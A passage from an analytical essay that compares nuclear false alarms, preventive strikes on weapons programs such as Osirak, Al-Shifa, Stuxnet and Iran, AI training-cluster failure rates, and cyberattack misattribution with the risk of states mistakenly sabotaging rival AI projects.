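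The participants still disagree about whether the Soviet fear was sincere. The National Security Archive contrasts Gates, a senior CIA official in 1983 who thinks it was, with Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the CIA's first analysis and has never accepted that view. Gates adds that the Soviets may not have expected an attack that month. The documents from Moscow show that senior figures were afraid to varying degrees, which fits either view of how close they came to acting.

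Able Archer resembles the AI problem more closely than the technical alarms do. Soviet officers were trying to infer intent from activities that had innocent explanations, and they could not use radar to check their conclusions. Their instructions also encouraged false alarms, because officers ordered not to miss anything had good reason to report doubtful signs. An intelligence service ordered not to miss an AI breakout would have the same incentive.

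### Why complex warning systems fail or hold

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity.

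Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control developed a more hopeful view, high-reliability theory. They found that organizations could run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents. In these organizations, leaders put safety first, several people or devices could perform each important check, and staff practiced constantly, learned from mistakes and had the authority to act when they saw a problem.

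The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected that history to support high-reliability theory because there had been no accidental nuclear war, but the near misses he found fitted Perrow's account better. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argued that officials blamed the 1979 and 1980 alarms on a chip or a tape when the design of the command system was at fault. He also thought the same errors could have turned out worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

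The records contain good evidence for both theories. Redundancy worked as high-reliability theory predicts, because officers with direct sensor data could see that NORAD's messages were wrong. But several errors came from measures intended to make the system safer or more reliable. Software for testing the computers caused the November 1979 alarm, and a message for testing the communication lines caused the June 1980 alarms.

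The Soviet system had similar accidents. In January 1978, while demonstrating a radar site in the Far East to a visiting party official, its commander ran the computer in training mode without telling his superiors. Every higher command center received a warning of a missile attack from China. Officers canceled the warning about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land. In March 1979 the system treated calibration data about an American missile as a real launch.

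In the mid-1970s, another Soviet technical fault sent about 30 missile command centers a false order to go on combat alert. All but one recognized the mistake, which gives a rough idea of how reliably people reject a false order. The remaining center put its unit on alert, but this did little harm because the unit could not start a war by itself. If 30 governments could each sabotage a rival's datacenters, rejecting false alarms 97 percent of the time would not be good enough.

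Learning from false alarms was harder than either government's assurances implied. Engineers could not recreate the failure of November 1979, and Brown told Carter that they could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests. Podvig adds that secrecy within the Soviet and Russian nuclear forces limited what one part could learn from another's mistakes.

### How close the alarms came to war

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* argues that the 1979 alarm ended well partly because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, so officers doubted it from the start. It quotes Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, who said that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Writers who share this concern usually point to missiles that can launch within minutes. A false warning that fools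 only a few people can still be dangerous if they are leaders with no time to reconsider.

In *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), the French strategist Bruno Tertrais reviewed dozens of crises and technical incidents since 1945 and argued that writers had overstated many of the best-known close calls. He thought prudent leaders and effective safeguards were enough to explain why no nuclear war had occurred, without crediting luck.

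The details of the four technical alarms mostly support Tertrais. Neither superpower's leaders ordered a nuclear response, and in the American cases officers found the error within minutes. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the alarms of June 1980 had "in no way" brought the United States close to nuclear war. Petrov was skeptical of his alarm at a time of high tension, which weakens the argument that officers could dismiss false alarms only because relations were calm.

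But safeguards that worked in these cases could have failed in others. No large false alarm is known to have reached a leader during a crisis as severe as the one over Cuba in 1962, when an attack would have seemed much more plausible. Then even a reliable check might take too long. The safeguards also differed by country, as the Soviet Union could wait for explosions, while the United States relied more on officers to correct the machines. According to the National Security Archive's 2012 account, the former missile officer Bruce Blair thought that American plans in the late 1970s to launch while under attack weakened the requirement to confirm an attack first.

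### Estimating the yearly risk

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler estimated the yearly chance of such a war. They modeled false alarms as a Poisson process, which treats them as random events with a steady average rate, and used a fault tree to trace the steps by which an alarm could pass each check and lead to a launch. The model distinguished between calm periods and crises. Because many inputs were uncertain, they ran it with a range of values for each. Their 90 percent interval for the yearly chance was about 0.02 to 7 percent.

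The chance of at least one such war in 30 years would be 0.6 percent at the lower figure and 89 percent at the upper figure. Records can help to estimate how often alarms occur, but they are much less useful for estimating how often a leader would act on a convincing one. If every threat assessment conference carried the same chance of a launch, four conferences without a launch would be statistically consistent with a chance as high as about 53 percent per conference. The count alone cannot rule out that implausibly high figure, so researchers have to rely on judgment about how leaders behave.

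The engineer Martin Hellman preferred a simpler method, estimating the yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war only to the nearest power of ten. He considered 10 percent almost certainly too high, given how long the world has survived. At that risk, the chance of 60 years without such a war would be only 0.2 percent. The same calculation does not distinguish well between lower risks, since the chance would be 55 percent at a yearly risk of 1 percent and 94 percent at 0.1 percent.

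Even this argument may give too much weight to survival. If a nuclear war had destroyed the societies that study nuclear risk, nobody would be left to record the failure, so researchers can examine only histories in which the safeguards held, however high the risk was. Philosophers disagree about how much this should change the estimate, but it is a reason not to treat a clean record as proof of good safeguards.

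The public record is also incomplete. The alarm of May 28, 1980 became public only in 2012, and Brown had advised Carter to make repairs "with a minimum of publicity". Blair wrote that American warning failures continued after 1980 without causing alerts, but there is no public count of them like the one Hart and Goldwater produced. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents have become public. Much less is public about China, India, Pakistan and the other nuclear powers.

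Selection can exaggerate the danger too, because dramatic stories spread more widely than their corrections. Later evidence has weakened the famous versions of the stories about the wrong tape, Petrov's refusal to pass on the alarm and Yeltsin's nuclear suitcase. James Scouras, who studies nuclear risk at Johns Hopkins University, values close calls mainly for revealing paths to war that nobody would have thought of, and they are better suited to that than to calculating a probability.

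### Missile warning and AI sabotage compared

A missile launch is a physical event with a known signature. American analysts could compare the heat from a suspected launch with recordings of earlier Soviet launches. Nobody has observed an AI breakout, and one might involve a change in software with no visible change in the datacenter running it.

States also learn quickly whether a missile warning was false, because if no missile lands within about half an hour, there was no attack. A state can suspect an AI project for months without any such test, and if it sabotages the project, it may destroy the evidence that would have shown the project was harmless.

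American officers had good reason to ignore the computer's warning when two independent kinds of sensor detected nothing. Detecting nothing is much weaker evidence when the possible threat is a secret AI project. In the earlier invented example, one alarm raised the probability of a real threat to 27 percent. If a second, independent source detects 98 percent of real threats and gives false alarms 5 percent of the time, the probability falls to less than 1 percent when that source detects nothing. If the source detects only 30 percent of real threats, with the same false alarm rate, the probability falls only to 21 percent.

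AI sabotage is safer in one respect, because officials might have weeks or months to look for other explanations, consult allies or question the rival, whereas Brzezinski had minutes. But extra time does not always correct a mistake. The KGB spent more than two years looking for signs of a Western attack, and by November 1983 it had a list of indicators that an ordinary exercise could match.

The Soviet Union could also wait because it had a secure second strike. A state that expects an AI breakout to leave it defenseless lacks that protection, but nuclear powers would still have it if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive a breakout.

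Officers also doubted nuclear warnings because the supposed attack made so little sense. A surprise attack in peacetime would have been suicidal, and five missiles would not have been enough. Everyone expects AI companies to build larger datacenters and train more capable models, so the context is less likely to make an analyst doubt an alarm.

The consequences of acting also differ. A leader who launched nuclear missiles by mistake could destroy both countries, whereas covert sabotage might only destroy some equipment and set a rival back a few months. Leaders are probably readier to order sabotage because a mistake would do less harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that serious missile alarms occur three times a year and one in 1,000 leads to an attack, so the yearly chance of a mistaken attack is 0.3 percent. If serious alarms about AI came only once every two years but one in ten led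 to sabotage, the yearly chance of mistaken sabotage would be about 5 percent.

The duty officers also had the advantage of practice. They evaluated possible threats nearly twice a week and usually learned within minutes whether they were right. Analysts who watch AI projects would seldom get such quick or clear feedback, so they might be as prone to false positives as the officials surveyed in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*.

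Precautions may also be harder to keep harmless. SAC could start its bombers' engines and shut them down again, though even this carried some risk. In 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with their own, and an American official could only say he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. A state preparing covert sabotage, however, may need to break into a rival's computers in advance, which the rival could reasonably regard as the beginning of an attack.

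The strongest point in favor of AI sabotage is that both countries would probably survive a mistake. They could investigate it, pay compensation and change their procedures, none of which would be possible after a nuclear war. These remedies depend on the attacker admitting what it did, and a government that chose covert sabotage would have reason to keep even its errors secret.

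## Attacks on suspected weapons programs

Governments have attacked suspected foreign weapons programs several times after assessing them from afar. These cases resemble AI sabotage more than missile warnings do, because the attackers had months to study ambiguous evidence about work that might have been peaceful. They also show how governments behave when the evidence turns out to be wrong.

### The soil sample from Al-Shifa

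On August 20, 1998, the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan, with cruise missiles. Al-Qaida had bombed two American embassies in East Africa 13 days earlier, and US officials believed the plant was linked to Osama bin Laden and to chemical weapons. Their main physical evidence was soil that an agent had secretly collected nearby. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, reported that American tests had found EMPTA, an ingredient of the nerve agent VX, but officials released few other details. According to CBS News' *Sudan Plant*, US officials had no doubt a week after the strike that the plant was linked to chemical weapons, because EMPTA's only known use was in nerve gas.

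The US government then made its claim hard to check. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch noted that the government withheld its evidence, rejected Sudan's call for a UN investigation and refused to let an independent laboratory analyze the soil. A chemist working for the plant's owner later took samples from the ruins and found no EMPTA.

Some people still defend the strike. An article in The New York Review of Books cites a CIA assessment that only weapons production could explain so much EMPTA in the soil. It adds that Jamal al-Fadl, a former associate of bin Laden, later testified about al-Qaida's work on chemical weapons in Khartoum. But his testimony could be true even if Al-Shifa made only medicines.

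No public evidence has shown that the plant made weapons, and the US government has never admitted a mistake. When the owner sued, a US court ruled that the president's judgment was immune from suit "whether inaccurate or not" (quoted in the International Crimes Database's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company et al. v. United States of America*). Victims of mistaken sabotage of AI compute might also have no remedy in the attacker's courts.

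### How analysts misjudged Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and the teams that searched Iraq afterward found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

A presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The judgment that Iraq had biological weapons rested largely on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. His reports reached Washington through German intelligence. Another source seemed to confirm them, but the analysts who wrote the estimate did not know that American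 military intelligence had already labeled that source a fabricator.

The judgment about chemical weapons depended heavily on satellite images of tanker trucks at munitions depots. Analysts thought the trucks were there to clean up chemical spills, and they saw more activity at the depots in 2002 than before. The commission found that satellites had also been photographing the sites more often, which could explain the apparent increase. An agency that began to watch a rival's datacenter more closely could likewise mistake more frequent images for more activity.

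Analysts also assumed that Iraq had the weapons, so they treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment. If a second sensor gives no alarm, analysts should consider a threat less likely, but those who expect the enemy to hide everything will not be reassured.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had come much closer to a nuclear bomb than the agencies had realized, and the commission thought this had made analysts determined not to underestimate Iraq again. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed their conclusions. But its mandate did not cover how policymakers used the intelligence, so it could not say whether a correct estimate would have prevented the war.

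### Osirak and the program that followed

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak research reactor in June 1981, before it started operating. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could inspect it under safeguards. But research reactors can also produce plutonium for bombs, and India had used one from Canada to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that if Israel had waited, Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, would have built several bombs.

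Israel first targeted Iraqi scientists for assassination and tried to sabotage nuclear facilities, then turned to air strikes when those steps proved insufficient, according to Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (2024). This sequence closely resembles the escalation ladder in MAIM. Iranian jets also attacked the Iraqi reactor that Israel later bombed, causing minor damage in September 1980.

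In *Revisiting Osirak*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer drew on new Iraqi sources and found that the Israeli raid triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower, more difficult technical route, but ten years later the country was on the threshold of a bomb. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief based on the research, says Iraq had meant to use the reactor to gain know-how that it could later apply to one better suited to making plutonium. Israel was therefore partly right about Iraq's long-term interest in weapons but wrong about the immediate danger.

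Scholars still disagree about whether Israel's raid on the Osiraq reactor delayed Iraq's nuclear program. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that it did, partly because the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium. Yadlin (2018), in *The Begin Doctrine*, defends the raid on the grounds that it completely destroyed the reactor. Israel also benefited indirectly, because France refused to help Iraq's nuclear program afterward. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done if Israel had not attacked, but the raid's apparent success is due in good part to the 1991 war, which stopped Iraq's covert program before it produced a bomb.

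Israel's 2007 attack on a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria is the best example of a state acting on a correct warning. Syria had been building the reactor secretly with North Korean help. After the attack, it bulldozed the ruins, did not retaliate and never rebuilt. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site. Bush's advisers were confident that it was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons program, and he declined because he expected "severe blowback". The two allies had much the same evidence, and the attack went ahead because the more alarmed one chose to act.

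How a country responds to an attack may depend on how advanced its nuclear program is. The Belfer Center brief suggests that a country with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too costly, while one that already knows how to make its own nuclear fuel may speed up its efforts. A study of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007 found that those that delayed a program came well before any threat was imminent. The evidence is usually weakest at that stage, so the most effective attacks are also among the hardest to justify. The same is likely true of attacks on AI projects.

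### What Stuxnet did to Iran's centrifuges

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the closest precedent for covert sabotage of a rival's technology. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while operators' screens showed normal readings. Journalists have traced the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally acknowledged involvement.

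Stuxnet is an unusual case of covert sabotage because IAEA inspectors were counting Iran's centrifuges at the time. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, used their figures to estimate that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. The number enriching uranium fell from about 4,900 in mid-2009 to about 3,800 early the next year, although ordinary breakdowns may account for some of the drop. Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing throughout, and by late 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

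American officials thought the Stuxnet sabotage had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Others saw little lasting effect, and the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that it may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its defenses. Even with good data, experts could not agree on how much Stuxnet had achieved. Their disagreement matters because the action threshold rises when sabotage achieves less.

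### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On June 13, 2025, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, scientists and military commanders. It called the attack "pre-emptive" and said that Iran was closer than ever to a nuclear weapon, according to a British parliamentary briefing reproduced in Tax Research UK's *The House of Commons Library on the Iran/Israel conflict* (2025). Iran said its program was peaceful. Three months before the attack, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. But Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is well above what its power plants needed and not far below weapons grade. Iran's capability was therefore real, and the disagreement was mainly about whether it intended to build a weapon.

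American bombers struck three Iranian sites on June 22. President Donald Trump said the attack had "obliterated" the nuclear program, but the Jewish Virtual Library's *The U.S.-Israeli Joint War on Iran* describes a leaked military intelligence assessment that the attack had delayed it by months. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, replied that newer intelligence showed much greater damage. Iran fired 14 missiles at an American base in Qatar, reportedly after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed on June 24. Iran then responded to the attack by suspending cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was.

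The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, in a much larger operation that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump said the goal was to "eliminate imminent threats from the Iranian regime", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026). The intelligence made public since then gives that claim only partial support:

- In written testimony on March 18, Gabbard said Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the 2025 strikes, as Hall and Schneid (2026) reported in TIME.
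- At the hearing itself, she said Iran had been trying to recover from the damage and still intended to rebuild, according to Al-Monitor (2026), a news site that covers the Middle East.
- Ratcliffe called Iran an "immediate threat" and pointed to its missile buildup, while Gabbard said that only the president could decide what was imminent, ABC News reported.
- Trump also said Iran would soon be able to hit the United States with a ballistic missile. Sources told Reuters that intelligence reports did not support this, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

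The underlying reports remain secret, and little is public about Israel's own intelligence. The war is also a poor test of nuclear warnings alone, because the attackers said they also wanted to change Iran's regime and destroy its missiles, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). Still, if Gabbard's written testimony was accurate, no nuclear breakout was under way when the war began.

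Iran retaliated against several countries and halted most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June did not last, and by late summer the two sides were fighting again with no talks under way, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026). By July, American analysts had concluded that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

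In September, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) described new alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site that Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike. Iran began planning a mountain facility in 2020, after an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz. Iran blamed saboteurs for the explosion, and the sabotage helped to create a target that was less visible and harder to destroy.

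### Which programs get attacked

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps listed every known attack on a nuclear program from 1941 to 2000, along with cases in which governments seriously considered one. They counted a case as serious consideration if a leader or cabinet-level official authorized an attack, advocated one in private or asked another country to help carry it out. They then tested which conditions made states more likely to attack or to consider attacking.

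Their main finding was that states act when a rival's bomb would seem especially threatening. The two countries had usually fought each other before, and the country with the nuclear program was usually authoritarian. Conflicting foreign policy interests also raised the risk. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a later chapter that draws on the data, Fuhrmann notes that every non-nuclear state attacked was undemocratic, although democracies such as Australia, France and India had also pursued or considered the bomb. Some of this pattern may reflect who attacked, since the United States, Britain and Israel carried out many of the strikes.

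The likely costs of an attack and its chances of success were much weaker predictors. Most measures of them had no statistically significant effect, which casts doubt on whether leaders weigh losses as the action threshold requires. But attacks are rare, and a dataset with so few of them could easily miss a real effect.

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) applied their findings to Iran and thought an attack less likely than news coverage implied. Neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran, and Iran's nuclear sites were too scattered for an attack to work well. The first condition changed in 2024, when Israel and Iran began to strike each other directly. The attacks of 2025 fit the statistical pattern, though few people in 2012 could have used it to predict them. A fight between the United States and China over some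 other issue might similarly make each more willing to attack the other's AI projects.

Sobek, Foster and Robison found that the risk of conflict rises as a state gets closer to a nuclear weapon. According to *Proliferation & Instability* (Sagerstrom, 2019), an undergraduate thesis that reviews the research, their results also show that the risk falls once the state has one. If AI follows the same pattern, the most dangerous period would come just before a suspected breakout.

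### Attacks in wartime, including those on datacenters

By 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps had found only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. The other strikes they found happened in countries already at war or in continuing conflict, and some had little to do with fear of a bomb. For example, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr power plant in the 1980s as part of a broader campaign against economic targets.

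Iran's attacks on datacenters in the Gulf belong in the same category as the raids on Bushehr. On March 1, 2026, drones directly struck two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another exploded near a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reported that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon, and that this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers. Amazon divides its UAE region into three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails, but the strikes knocked out two. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reported that about 60 cloud services were disrupted, and Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the outages affected banking and payments.

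The outages show that attacks on vulnerable datacenters can harm people who have nothing to do with AI. But wartime strikes like these provide almost no evidence about false alarms. The UAE's new plan for its largest AI project suggests that other governments may respond to the threat of attack as Iran did, by making their facilities harder to hit and harder to watch.

### When leaders held back

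Governments have often considered attacks they did not carry out. The table below lists some of the cases Fuhrmann describes and what became of each target's nuclear program.

| Possible attacker | Target | What happened | Target's nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China, early 1960s | Officials studied air strikes and sabotage | First test in 1964 |
| Egypt | Israel, 1967 | Egypt planned to destroy the Dimona reactor | Probably had a crude bomb in 1967 |
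| Soviet Union | China, 1969 | Moscow considered strikes during a border conflict | Already had them |
| Soviet Union | South Africa, 1970s | Moscow asked for American help, without success | Built six, then dismantled them |
| India | Pakistan, 1982–87 | India approved a raid, then called it off | First tests in 1998 |
| Pakistan | India, 1984 | Officials considered strikes during a crisis | First test in 1974 |
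| United States | North Korea, 1994 | The two countries reached a temporary deal | First test in 2006 |

Every target in the table either had nuclear weapons or later built them. Their rivals suspected them correctly but did not attack, whereas the attacks on Al-Shifa and on Iraq in 2003 relied on evidence that did not hold up. This contrast partly reflects which cases become famous, and governments may also have quietly considered attacking harmless programs. Still, it suggests that the strength of the evidence did not decide most cases.

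The expected consequences of an attack seem to have mattered more than the statistics imply. American officials feared the military consequences of attacking China or North Korea, and Indian officials feared international condemnation if they bombed Pakistan's enrichment plant. India and Pakistan later agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations.

President John F. Kennedy's officials considered using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities or sending saboteurs from Taiwan. In 1963 they also sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one the following month, but the danger proved manageable. Within ten years, Sagerstrom writes, China's relations with the United States were more stable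 than they had been for decades.

The record probably overstates the risk of open attacks between nuclear powers, because most of the countries attacked were weaker than their attackers and almost none had nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and both have more to lose than Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. However, Iraq tried to hit Israel's Dimona nuclear site with missiles in 1991, which shows that a nuclear arsenal does not always protect a nuclear site once a war has begun.

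The record is much less reassuring about covert sabotage. The dataset covers uses of force against facilities, so it contains little evidence about cyberattacks, and Iran, the target of Stuxnet, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Threats that nobody carries out can also cause false alarms. In August 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities, and word of Soviet plans reached Beijing. That October, China's leaders feared that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators might be cover for a surprise attack. They left the capital and put their forces on alert, but the plane carried only the negotiators.

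## Accidents taken for sabotage, and sabotage blamed on the wrong state

A government that fears sabotage may mistake an ordinary fault in its own datacenters for an attack, or recognize an attack and blame the wrong country. To avoid both errors, it needs attribution, which means working out who or what caused an attack or a failure. This is hard with AI compute, partly because large training runs break down frequently even without sabotage.

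### How often training fails on its own

Developers train large models on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), which usually have to work in step for weeks or months. When one fails, the whole run may stop and restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a large language model on about 16,000 GPUs, lists 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of them, and the other 419 averaged about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unplanned interruptions, the GPUs' memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35.

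Larger clusters fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) studied a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs and estimated that a run on 100,000 would have a failure every 18 minutes. The usual restart would take up to 10 minutes. The paper presents a method that lets most of the machines keep training while a failed group recovers, which shortens the delay to about three minutes but does not make failures less frequent.

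The symptoms of a failure often do not reveal its cause. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three months of failures at the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Its monitoring system found 38,236 explicit failures, which came with a clear error message or other indicator, and 5,948 implicit ones, in which a job froze or slowed down. In one month, 26 of the company's largest jobs froze. Hardware or other infrastructure caused 21 of the freezes, and the engineers' own code caused five.

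Silent data corruption is especially hard to trace because the chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. One machine's bad results can spread to all the others when they combine their work. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from silent corruption and other numerical errors to seven servers, but the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, suddenly jumped to enormous values.

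Companies also have little reason to find the exact cause of every failure. ByteDance's system is designed to isolate suspect machines quickly, and it will remove a whole group of them if that restarts training sooner. This saves money, but an investigator who later suspected sabotage might find that nobody had established what went wrong.

Automated tools handle most failures well, but identifying the faulty server does not show whether the fault was deliberate. Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times during the 54 days of Llama 3 training. On the newer clusters, they deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test a diagnostic tool, which identified the correct server 97.8 percent of the time.

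### Why covert sabotage makes ordinary faults suspicious

If covert sabotage looks exactly like a normal fault, inspecting the damage cannot help officials tell which one occurred, and they can rely only on what they already believed about their rivals.

In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, 7 of 678 unexpected interruptions, or about 1 percent, had no known cause. Another 61 were timeouts, which Meta's earlier paper had classed as unexplained. If 1 percent of failures stayed unexplained on a cluster that failed every 18 minutes, its operator would face about 290 mysteries a year. Officials who thought that a rival caused one in 1,000 of these would probably ignore them all. If the rival then announced that it was prepared to sabotage AI projects, and officials raised their estimate to one in ten, they would believe they were suffering 29 attacks a year, although nothing in the datacenter had changed.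 (Both estimates are invented.)

Timing is also weak evidence of sabotage. If failures occur at random every 18 minutes on average, the chance of at least one in the hour after a rival issues an ultimatum is 96 percent. At the rate Google estimated for silent corruption, the chance of at least one case in the week after the ultimatum is between 39 and 63 percent.

Most of these failures are too small to start a conflict. Nobody would retaliate over a ten-minute restart, and a saboteur who wanted to delay a project by months would have to cause much more damage. Neither of Meta's lists includes the loss of a whole datacenter. Rarer accidents, such as a fire or a long power cut, are more likely to alarm a government, as are months of unexplained disappointing results.

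A power cut could be particularly hard to interpret, because the MAIM escalation ladder includes attacks on the power supply and training itself strains the grid. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that a datacenter's power demand can change almost instantly by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of GPUs start or stop together.

Officials can also fail to recognize a foreign attack. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) reports that while Stuxnet was damaging Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, poor engineering or domestic saboteurs. A state that discovers it missed one such attack has good reason to re-examine every breakdown it had considered accidental.

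### Intrusions blamed on the wrong party

In 1998 the US Department of Defense discovered that intruders were taking sensitive data from military networks. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq over UN weapons inspections. The department's investigators, in an inquiry called Solar Sunrise, at first attributed the attacks to Iraq. Baliga and colleagues write that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

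Iraq was a plausible suspect because of the crisis, and the route of the attack seemed to fit, although the teenagers had not tried to frame anyone. A similar coincidence could mislead a government whose AI cluster failed during a dispute over Taiwan.

Other attackers have planted false clues. During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware known as Olympic Destroyer struck the Games' computers. American authorities concluded that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, was responsible and had used North Korean internet addresses to divert suspicion. North Korea was a plausible suspect because it was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures. The US National Security Agency says Russian hackers have also used Iranian tools to break into organizations in the Middle East.

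An exercise can cause a false alarm too. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee warned the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired hackers to simulate a Russian attack, and the national committee did not realize that the attempt was a test.

Investigators eventually corrected all these errors, which is how we know about them. A misattribution that was never corrected would still appear in the record as a successful attribution. We can therefore use these cases to understand how such mistakes happen, but not to estimate how common they are.

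### The cybersecurity dilemma

A state that correctly identifies an intruder may still not know what the intruder wanted. The political scientist Robert Jervis analyzed the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cybersecurity, applied this idea to computer networks and called it the cybersecurity dilemma. States break into each other's networks partly to learn whether they are in danger. But an intruder who can read files can often go on to damage them, so the victim may mistake spying for preparation for sabotage.

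The dilemma is acute for MAIM because espionage and covert sabotage are adjacent steps on its escalation ladder. Suppose state A breaks into state B's AI laboratory to check whether an intelligence recursion has begun. If B finds the intruder, it may conclude that A is about to sabotage the laboratory. The more A spies, the more often B is likely to find intruders.

B can remove an intruder without working out what the intruder wanted, which is much safer than retaliating. But A then loses its view of the laboratory and may wonder why B was so eager to shut it out. A reasonable response to one kind of false alarm can therefore make the other kind more likely. Satellite images and inspections create less of this problem because neither lets the observer damage the computers.

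### When several states are suspects

Baliga and colleagues modeled how uncertain attribution affects deterrence when more than one state could be guilty. Deterrence in their model means discouraging attacks such as sabotage, rather than discouraging an AI project. The model has one defender, which here would be the state that owns the datacenter, and several potential attackers. At most one of them randomly gets an opportunity to attack, and that state decides whether to take it.

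The defender does not see what happened. It receives a signal, which represents all its evidence about whether there was an attack and who was responsible, and then decides whether to retaliate and against whom. It can make three kinds of error:

- It raises a false alarm if it perceives an attack when there was none.
- It fails to detect an attack that did happen.
- It misidentifies the attacker.

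Each potential attacker strikes if the benefit is greater than the added risk of retaliation. The defender gains y from retaliating against a guilty state and loses 1 − y from retaliating against an innocent one. If β is the probability that a suspect is guilty, retaliation yields y − (1 − β) on average, so the defender retaliates whenever β is greater than 1 − y. If y is one half, the defender must be more than 50 percent sure that the suspect is guilty.

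An invented example shows why one state's aggression encourages others. Suppose A and C each attack B's datacenters in one year out of ten, but never in the same year. Evidence implicating A appears after 60 percent of A's attacks and in 2 percent of years with no attack. It also appears after 30 percent of C's attacks, because C sometimes imitates A. When B sees this evidence, there is a 57 percent chance that A attacked, and B retaliates against A.

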